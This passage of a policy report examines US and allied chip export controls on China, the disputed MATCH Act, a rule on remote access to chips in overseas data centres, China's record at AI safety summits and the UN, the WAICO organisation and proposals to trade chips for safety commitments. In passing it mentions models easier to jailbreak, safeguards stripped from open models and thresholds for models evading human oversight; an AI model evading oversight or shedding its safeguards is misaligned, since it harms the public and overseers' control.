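The allied rules were also designed more loosely than the American ones. Neither country's rules name China, and officials in both decide each licence case by case. The American rules depend on the machine, the buyer and what the buyer's factory makes. They also restrict the work Americans can do. American engineers had to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but their Japanese colleagues could continue.

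Chinese factories bought what chipmaking machines they could before the rules tightened, raising China's share of ASML's machine sales from 14 percent in 2022 to nearly half in early 2024.

The United States then used threats and rewards to narrow the difference. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it claimed authority over the older immersion machine if it contained any American parts and was bound for an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch government took over licensing of that model in September 2024. The same month, the United States created the "implemented export controls" licence exception, which eases trade with countries that adopt matching rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes. In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions,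 and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls to much foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own.

Taiwan and South Korea have taken part less formally. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list in June 2025, after analysts found TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei AI chip. South Korea has more to lose, since Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in large factories in China and need American permission to send chipmaking tools there.

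### The quarrel over the MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would settle the remaining differences by law. It would give allies 150 days to bring their controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they did not, the United States would impose the limits on their companies itself. The bill covers immersion machines and support for equipment already in China.

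The ban on servicing may be harsher than the ban on sales. Lithography machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, so losing support would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make today, while a sales ban only limits what they can add. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

The Dutch government is publicly fighting the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that it went "too far" because it also covered technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He said the Netherlands would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it. The Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that they risked undermining the technological lead they wanted to protect,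 according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" during an appearance with the French president in Paris.

Supporters have attached the bill to the annual defence budget law, which Congress hopes to pass by the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said in early December that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports to China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on such limits through consultation.

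The 2023 coalition is still in place, and the Netherlands, one of its most important members, is not offering to drop its existing controls. But it is resisting further controls because it objects to Congress deciding what a Dutch company may sell and to losing a market that provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

### Renting chips in other people's data centres

The chips China can make at home depend on the chipmaking machines it has. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad doesn't need to make or import chips, and until November 2026 American rules mostly allowed such rentals.

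The reason goes back to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, anyone shipping advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China has needed a licence, wherever the chips were going. Alibaba therefore needed American permission to fill its own data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips, but a Malaysian company could build the data centre and rent the chips to Alibaba without permission.

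The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this arrangement in two ways. First, a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including their indirect owners.

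The other part depends on the chips' destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the United States thinks companies there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

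"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres count together if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing one cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer years after it bought its chips.

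According to the rule's text, it took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November. Tang, however, reported for the Associated Press on 16 November that it took effect immediately. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which suits companies such as ByteDance, but the same chips can train a language model at night. A Chinese firm could still rent several small, unconnected clusters, which would be poor for training one large model but adequate for running existing models.

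The rule also stops short of a ban. Officials will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, which gives the United States something new to grant or withhold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also negotiates the AI dialogue with China, so he is well placed to link the licences to the talks, though he has given no sign that he will.

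### What the host countries will enforce

American officials cannot easily inspect a server hall in Johor, Malaysia, so the rule depends on the cooperation of foreign governments. It includes a warning that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, downgrade their trade status or put companies there on the Entity List.

Singapore's government answered carefully, saying it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. It was also studying a rule that could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom, as Garekar (2026) put it in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore has already investigated Megaspeed, the local company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, over possible false declarations about servers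 that went to Malaysia and perhaps onward.

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, has told operators to comply with US rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but he refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

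Anwar's position seems fairly typical of what the United States can expect from host countries. They will help police American chips because they want more of them, but they will not shut out China. If Huawei can one day export enough good chips, Malaysian data centres could use them to serve Chinese customers without breaking any American rule.

### How China treats the allies

China has both punished and courted the countries that cooperate with the United States. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It said the measure was not aimed at any particular country, but few people in the industry believed that.

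China's sharpest retaliation against the Netherlands came in October 2025, over the chipmaker Nexperia rather than lithography. On 30 September the Dutch government had used emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips in Nijmegen, citing mismanagement. Nexperia's parent company was on the US Entity List, so the new American ownership rule covered Nexperia too. Within days of the Dutch action, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its products, from exporting them, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. China relented after Trump and Xi met in Busan, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The US and China had largely settled the Netherlands' dispute between themselves, which may help explain why Dutch ministers now talk so much about sovereignty.

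In 2026 China mostly courted the Netherlands. Its commerce minister received Sjoerdsma in July to discuss stable chip supplies and market access (Li 2026, *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*). In November Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the Netherlands a "gateway" between China and Europe, the state-run Global Times reported (Zhang 2026, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*). The same day, his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the MATCH Act from passing. After reporting his remarks, the Chinese news site Guancha included the foreign ministry's standing appeal to other countries to "resist coercion".

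China treated Japan much more harshly, for reasons that have little to do with chipmaking machines. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and their suppliers, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. The two countries have similar chip controls, so the difference in treatment suggests that China ranks Taiwan above chips, as it did in the 1990s. China may also hope to separate the Europeans from the United States.

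China has so far responded to the November data centre rule only with statements. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" and asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry complained that the rule contradicted common understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua. Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue. A week earlier, the United States had extended its own part of the trade truce, the pause on the Entity List ownership rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of that pause to 10 January 2027, the same day that China's pause on its rare earth controls ends.

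### Does a united coalition make China bargain?

Supporters of allied pressure argue that China will negotiate once it cannot get around the controls. They are partly right. China still has no substitute for ASML's best machines, and its AI companies are short of computing power. If the allies kept supplying what the United States withheld, China would have little reason to make concessions in exchange for relief from US controls.

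But nobody has tested the argument properly, because China has always had a way around the controls. Japan and the Netherlands acted nine to eleven months after the United States. Chinese factories then stockpiled machines, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad for three more years. One could conclude that the coalition should close these gaps, or equally that a coalition of exporters will always have them, because each member loses sales for a security benefit that all of them share.

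The argument is also incomplete, because a chip shortage gives China a reason to bargain only if someone has told it what would end the shortage. In 1991 the United States told China what it had to do to get missile sanctions lifted, and China eventually did it. The chip and machine controls have no such terms. Dutch and American officials justify them by the military uses of the technology, which no promise about AI safety would remove. The data centre rule cites cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, dangers that an AI safety agreement might cover, but it deals with them by denying China computing power.

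### Or does it speed self-reliance?

China says the controls have backfired. In April 2023 Foreign Minister Qin Gang told his Japanese counterpart that a blockade would only strengthen China's determination to rely on itself.

A good deal of evidence supports him. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign tools, which were better, so Chinese toolmakers had few chances to improve. The controls took that choice away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers, though the machine had not yet made working chips.

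China began this effort before the controls. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, followed by a second fund in 2019 with 204 billion and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. The regular interval suggests a long-term plan, and the rising amounts are consistent with American pressure making the plan more urgent. It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to the allies, because the United States had cut off Huawei before any ally joined in, and that alone would have given Chinese planners most of their reason to want domestic chips.

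The two claims conflict less than their supporters think, because tighter controls can leave China short of chips for several years and also make it work harder to replace them. If so, the coalition's bargaining power is temporary, and threatening to stop servicing machines would use it up fastest. A cutoff would hurt Chinese factories at once, and the threat of one would convince any Chinese officials who still had doubts that foreign machines are a liability.

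### Allied moves and China's AI diplomacy

The record is short, and it does not fit well with the idea that allied unity drew China into AI talks. If it had, China's engagement should have deepened after the allies acted together and stalled when they disagreed.

| Period | Allied position | China's next steps on AI |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch controls take effect | Xi agrees in November to AI talks with the United States |
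| September 2024 | The Netherlands widens its controls | China declines the Seoul text on military AI that month and accepts the Lima sentence in November |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its machine controls and exempts the Netherlands and Japan | No official talks on AI risk until 2026 |
| May–September 2026 | Congress considers forcing allies to align | China agrees to a dialogue, then to an incident channel |
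| November 2026 | The Netherlands fights the MATCH Act; Asian hosts weigh the data centre rule | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety |

The first row is the best evidence that allied pressure worked. Xi agreed to talk about AI at a summit with Biden two and a half months after the Dutch controls took effect. But the two leaders also restarted drug cooperation and military contacts there, which are unrelated to lithography, and both governments had been trying for months to repair relations after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Xi's complaint to Biden was about American controls.

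The Dutch measures of September 2024 came before both a refusal and an agreement, so they support neither side. We can learn little about China from the long silence after December 2024, because the incoming Trump administration did not want the talks.

China took its largest steps in 2026, when the allies were arguing. The Dutch and Japanese controls stayed in force all that year, but they were also in force in 2025, when Washington and Beijing held no talks on AI risk. The United States loosened its own limits in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened H200 exports to case-by-case review. Mythos and a change of mind in Washington explain the difference between the two years better than anything the Netherlands or Japan did.

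The allies also have not asked China for anything on AI safety in exchange for chipmaking machines. When Dutch and Chinese ministers met in 2026, the published topics were supply chains, market access and the MATCH Act.

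## Safety summits, the United Nations and China's own AI organisation

Dutch and Chinese ministers did not publicly discuss AI safety when they met in 2026, but both governments have attended larger meetings where it was a main subject. Since 2023 governments have negotiated texts on AI at safety summits, at conferences on military AI and at the UN. China accepted most of these texts and declined a few. Nobody was offering it chips in return, so its choices suggest what it will agree to without a concession.

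### The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some British politicians wanted to keep China out, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited it, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it doesn't oblige its signatories to act. China signed even though the United States had tightened its chip rules two weeks earlier.

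China took part only on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, without China, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release.

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. The leaders met by video without China. A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session the next day but did not sign the statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or could evade human oversight. A government that accepts such thresholds will find it harder to refuse actual limits later.

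One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, went further than its government. In Seoul, it joined 15 other developers in promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below such thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company could set its own thresholds.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France shifted attention from extreme risks to jobs, energy and access. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, and signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with about 60 other parties. The statement contained less about safety than those from earlier summits. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech, while the British government complained that the statement did too little on national security.

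India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both China and the United States were among the 86 countries that endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, a position the Trump administration apparently considered compatible with endorsing a voluntary declaration.

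### Military AI

A separate series of conferences, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), deals with weapons and command systems. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a modest "call to action". China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which included language on nuclear weapons, but accepted a narrower sentence in Lima ten weeks later.

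The third conference took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and China and the United States were not among them. The declaration called for governments to keep clear chains of command over AI weapons, test them thoroughly and share information about how they oversee them. It was not binding, and it let governments withhold information for national security reasons.

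### Outside the network of safety institutes

From late 2023 several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. They agreed at the Seoul summit to link these institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a founding member, and it had still not joined when the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" in December 2025.

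China had no obvious counterpart to send in 2024. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and state-backed institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event in Paris and presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. It is a coalition rather than a government agency, and its members do the research.

The institutes test models jointly and compare their methods, which is close to the third level of engagement, exchanging technical information. China is absent from that level partly because the members keep it out, and they have reasons to, since test results can reveal weaknesses in a model or ways to misuse it. Individual Chinese scientists have had more access than their institutions. China nominated an expert to the panel that advised the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks that the Bletchley summit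 commissioned.

### The United Nations

The two governments cooperated most in the General Assembly in 2024, when each supported the other's non-binding resolution on AI. In March the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American text about safe and trustworthy systems, which China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored. In July, with American support, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, Sun (2026), the coordinator for AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, put the July resolution first among the country's contributions to global governance since Xi's 2023 Initiative.

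That September, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled their terms on 26 August 2025, limiting both to civilian AI. The panel's 40 scientists summarise evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

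The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Neither body can make rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. China can therefore support the UN as the "main channel" without expecting it to restrict any Chinese company soon.

### What China's choices track

The table below lists the main texts in order. The last is a statement on emerging technologies that ministers from the Group of 20 major economies (G20) agreed on 2 September 2026, under the US presidency of the group. It covered subjects such as pro-innovation policy and training workers, according to *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

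| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Proposed | Supported |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
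| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | In favour | Against |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |

The host country explains little about which summit texts China accepts. China accepted texts in the Netherlands, Britain and France but declined them in South Korea and Spain, although all five countries are American allies.

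American policy does not explain the pattern either. China has signed both with the United States and without it, and has refused both when the United States signed and when the United States refused. If China simply followed or opposed the United States, it would not have done all four.

Exclusion explains China's choices somewhat better. China backed all of these texts at the UN, where nobody can exclude it, and it declined to sign the Seoul ministers' statement the day after other leaders had met without it. But the organisers of the Bletchley summit also excluded China from part of the meeting, and it still signed the declaration there.

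The content of a declaration is the best guide to whether China will sign it. China signed a declaration about catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, so alarming language alone does not put it off. The texts it declined went further in describing what a government should do, such as defining when a model is too dangerous, keeping humans involved in every step toward a nuclear launch, or telling other countries how it supervises its weapons. In February 2026, China declined the A Coruña declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one within about three weeks. American chip policy and US-China relations were the same for both, and only the demands differed much.

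This reasoning may be somewhat circular, since it is easy to call a text demanding once a government has turned it down. Other countries' behaviour is a partial check. Most of those at A Coruña did not endorse its declaration, and about 40 of the roughly 100 at the 2024 military conference rejected the blueprint, so China was not alone in finding these texts uncomfortable. The check fails for the Seoul ministers' statement, which nearly everyone else signed. There, China's resentment at being left out may have mattered as much as the wording.

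### How WAICO came about

China has also built its own forum, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, when he unveiled China's action plan for AI governance (Carnegie, 2026). Xi promoted it that autumn at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Trump had already flown home after meeting Xi in Busan, which left Xi free to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025).

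Representatives of 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. Roytburg noted that the list included no major Western democracy.

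Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a private conversation with a Chinese official, who said the government planned to expand the membership greatly.

The organisation barely exists in law yet, because its agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

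### What WAICO can do

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI widely available, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. To pursue them, it may match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, share good practice, and support open-source development.

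A Council of all the members will make decisions, supported by a Secretariat in Shanghai. At least two-thirds of the members must be present, and they are supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a proposal. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum and as few as 14 could approve a decision.

Members will pay according to the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and earn revenue from its projects. Large donors could therefore have considerable influence, though the agreement forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes.

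The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO do not include inspecting models, capping the computing power used to train them or passing on warnings about incidents. He thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles and that its work could then shape UN negotiations. For now, joining commits a government to meetings, a subscription and some general principles. Of the four levels of engagement, WAICO offers regular attendance and agreed statements. It could add exchanges of technical information, but its members have not yet agreed to any about dangerous models.

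### The appeal to developing countries

WAICO offers fairly concrete help to governments with few chips and few AI researchers. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and AI cooperation centres with regional groups in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world. China will also give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Membership carries no conditions about values or systems of government, according to Developing Telecoms' *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO*. The AI safety institutes, by contrast, have mostly invited countries that can contribute to testing.

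Chinese open models are probably a stronger attraction than the training places. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference, and Chatham House notes that users can adapt it and run it far more cheaply than the leading American models. It argues that China's bid to lead on governance would gain little support without good models. Governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's may never train a frontier model, but they can build services on an open one that nobody abroad can switch off.

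The United States has helped China's case by being unpredictable. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a Slovak think tank's collection of expert comments, mentions short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. China may look like the more stable supplier, although its restrictions on rare earths and planned AI export controls give the organisation's members reason to be wary of it too.

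### A contribution to safety or a rival bloc

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN. The agreement calls for convergence with UN processes, and Guterres's attendance gave that claim some support. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes the launch as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. A Chinese institute's analysis in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* is more openly competitive, describing a Chinese path based on openness and development that is diverging from an American one based on export controls.

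Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, makes the most careful version of the rival-bloc argument in the CEIAS collection. He thinks WAICO can make Chinese practices seem normal by training officials, setting standards and convening governments, even if it doesn't replace any existing forum. Members can then promote those practices in more influential bodies such as the UN. He worries especially about China's idea of cyber sovereignty, under which each state controls information within its borders without much regard for human rights law.

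Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly a body for making rules. So far it seems to her to bring together aid and technology projects that China was already running with individual countries. Its value to China may be new partners and a standing group of supporters at the UN, while Chinese norms spread through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt.

Her account fits the evidence better than the idea that the members form a bloc. Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam also want American chips and investment, so few members are likely to side with China against the United States just because they belong to the organisation. But a group that votes together on AI at the UN would still be useful to China, and a shared wish for technology would be enough to keep its members voting together.

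Critics are only partly right that China's forum ignores extreme risks. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, issued in Shanghai the day after the signing, warns that frontier models could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading companies to give their models "necessary guardrails". It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves, and for emergency procedures against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. These concerns resemble those that Mythos raised in Beijing that spring.

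But China issued this statement as host of the conference, so the other governments present did not have to sign it. It names no test that a model must pass and no authority to judge the result. It does not mention engineered diseases, and its only reference to loss of control is a phrase about keeping AI "under human control". Most of its 15 points are about industry, data, jobs and development. That is a reasonable agenda for countries whose immediate problem is too little AI, but it does not address most of the dangers that worry frontier laboratories.

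WAICO could still improve safety indirectly. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If members insisted on better testing before adopting Chinese models, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide it. Foreign customers have more influence over Moonshot or Alibaba than any summit declaration does, but this would work only if they cared more about safeguards than price.

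### The Security Council in September 2026

The conflict between safety and access became public at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the Council along with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chaired the UN panel. Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

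Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face thought the main danger was instead that a few companies and countries would control the technology.

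The American representative rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, wanted to keep humans in control of AI but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. Dar also backed China's initiative for global AI cooperation and welcomed the UN's first Dialogue, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

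Roytburg reads Dar's warning as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few closed models over open ones. Xi had made a similar point in Shanghai in July, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Many governments that have no dispute with the United States share the worry. A week after the session, developing countries were calling for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

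Dar was partly right. A rule that only the richest laboratories can afford to follow will protect their market as well as the public. The new American data centre rule also affects Malaysian and Brazilian users as well as Chinese ones. But a ban on denying technology in the name of safety would also forbid some sensible precautions. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most of the world because criminals could have used it to break into banks. Pakistan's own purchases of Chinese missiles and nuclear equipment in the 1990s made its region more dangerous.

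China once made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty addressed this by promising members help with peaceful nuclear technology while requiring those without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors. No AI text China has signed contains a comparable exchange.

### Whether American absence helps

Trump has repeatedly rejected global rules on AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). In Shenzhen in November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His government has still endorsed voluntary texts in New Delhi and at the G20 and agreed to an incident channel with China, but it refuses to accept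 any international body with authority over American companies.

American absence has made it easier for China to look responsible. In Paris and at the UN, China could side with most of the world simply by agreeing, and it launched WAICO without an American competitor. But China's ambition to lead predates Trump's return to office. Its Initiative and its UN resolution both date from the Biden years, when the United States was active in the summits and the UN.

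American absence discourages China from making commitments that require real sacrifices. A training limit that bound only Chinese companies would leave China further behind and still exposed to any accident in an American laboratory. Chinese officials could reasonably refuse such a limit until the United States joined, even if they took the risks very seriously. They could also call for global rules without taking the risks seriously, knowing that the United States would block them.

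Steps that China can take without American consent would be better evidence of which kind of official is in charge than its speeches at the UN. China could report serious AI incidents to other WAICO members, or let researchers from Brazil or Singapore test its models before release, but it has not publicly offered to do either. Both steps would lose it little to the United States and gain it some of the trust that it says Western countries withhold.

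WAICO's membership may also make it harder for China to restrict foreign downloads of dangerous models, an important safety measure. Chatham House reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, and warns that restrictions would reduce the models' appeal abroad. A Chinese model that could hack as well as Mythos would be a strong candidate for such a restriction. But many WAICO members joined to get open technology, and Pakistan has already objected at the Security Council to withholding it on safety grounds.

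## Proposals for a bargain: chips for safety, a coalition's offer, and work in parallel

None of the texts on AI that China has signed trades technology for safety commitments, but several people outside government have designed such a trade. Others want the United States and China to work on safety without trading anything. The two groups disagree mainly about whether China needs an outside incentive to make its AI safer, and whether it would keep its word after accepting one.

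### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supported the US chip controls in early 2023. By the spring of 2026 he wanted the United States to consider trading them away. He had just spent eight days in China promoting a book and had about 30 conversations about AI there. Researchers and executives kept bringing up AI safety unprompted, though friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in it.

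In an interview with The Wire China, Mallaby argued that criminals and terrorists could download an open Chinese model as capable as Mythos and strip out its safeguards. He therefore wants the US and Chinese governments to review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most capable ones. He expects other countries to go along because only the United States and China can build advanced AI independently.

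Mallaby would offer looser chip controls as a "sweetener" if China refused to agree without one. He would not lift the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could start while they remain in place. But he doubts the controls achieve much, since he estimates that Chinese laboratories are only about six months behind. He also thinks China can hardly see the controls as anything but aggression. He admits that his visit was not a survey, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little will to do anything except accelerate.

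Chinese writers rarely propose the trade so directly. The Fudan analysts came close when they called chips a test of both sides' sincerity. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, regrets the American focus on winning a race and presents safety as one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together. An open offer would be awkward for China's government, which says it takes AI risks seriously for its own reasons, because asking for chips in return would suggest that it had been holding precautions back. Some in China also distrust safety talks. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

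Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment opposes trading chips for safety cooperation. He thinks China's own testing for extreme risks has made talks based on shared interest possible without such a trade. His colleague Matt Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the trade might not even work, because making advanced AI safe is an unsolved problem that keeps changing, and progress requires people who want to solve it. Officials who treated safety as "a half-hearted concession" would, in his view, make little real effort. Sheehan would leave the talks if chips were all China wanted from them.

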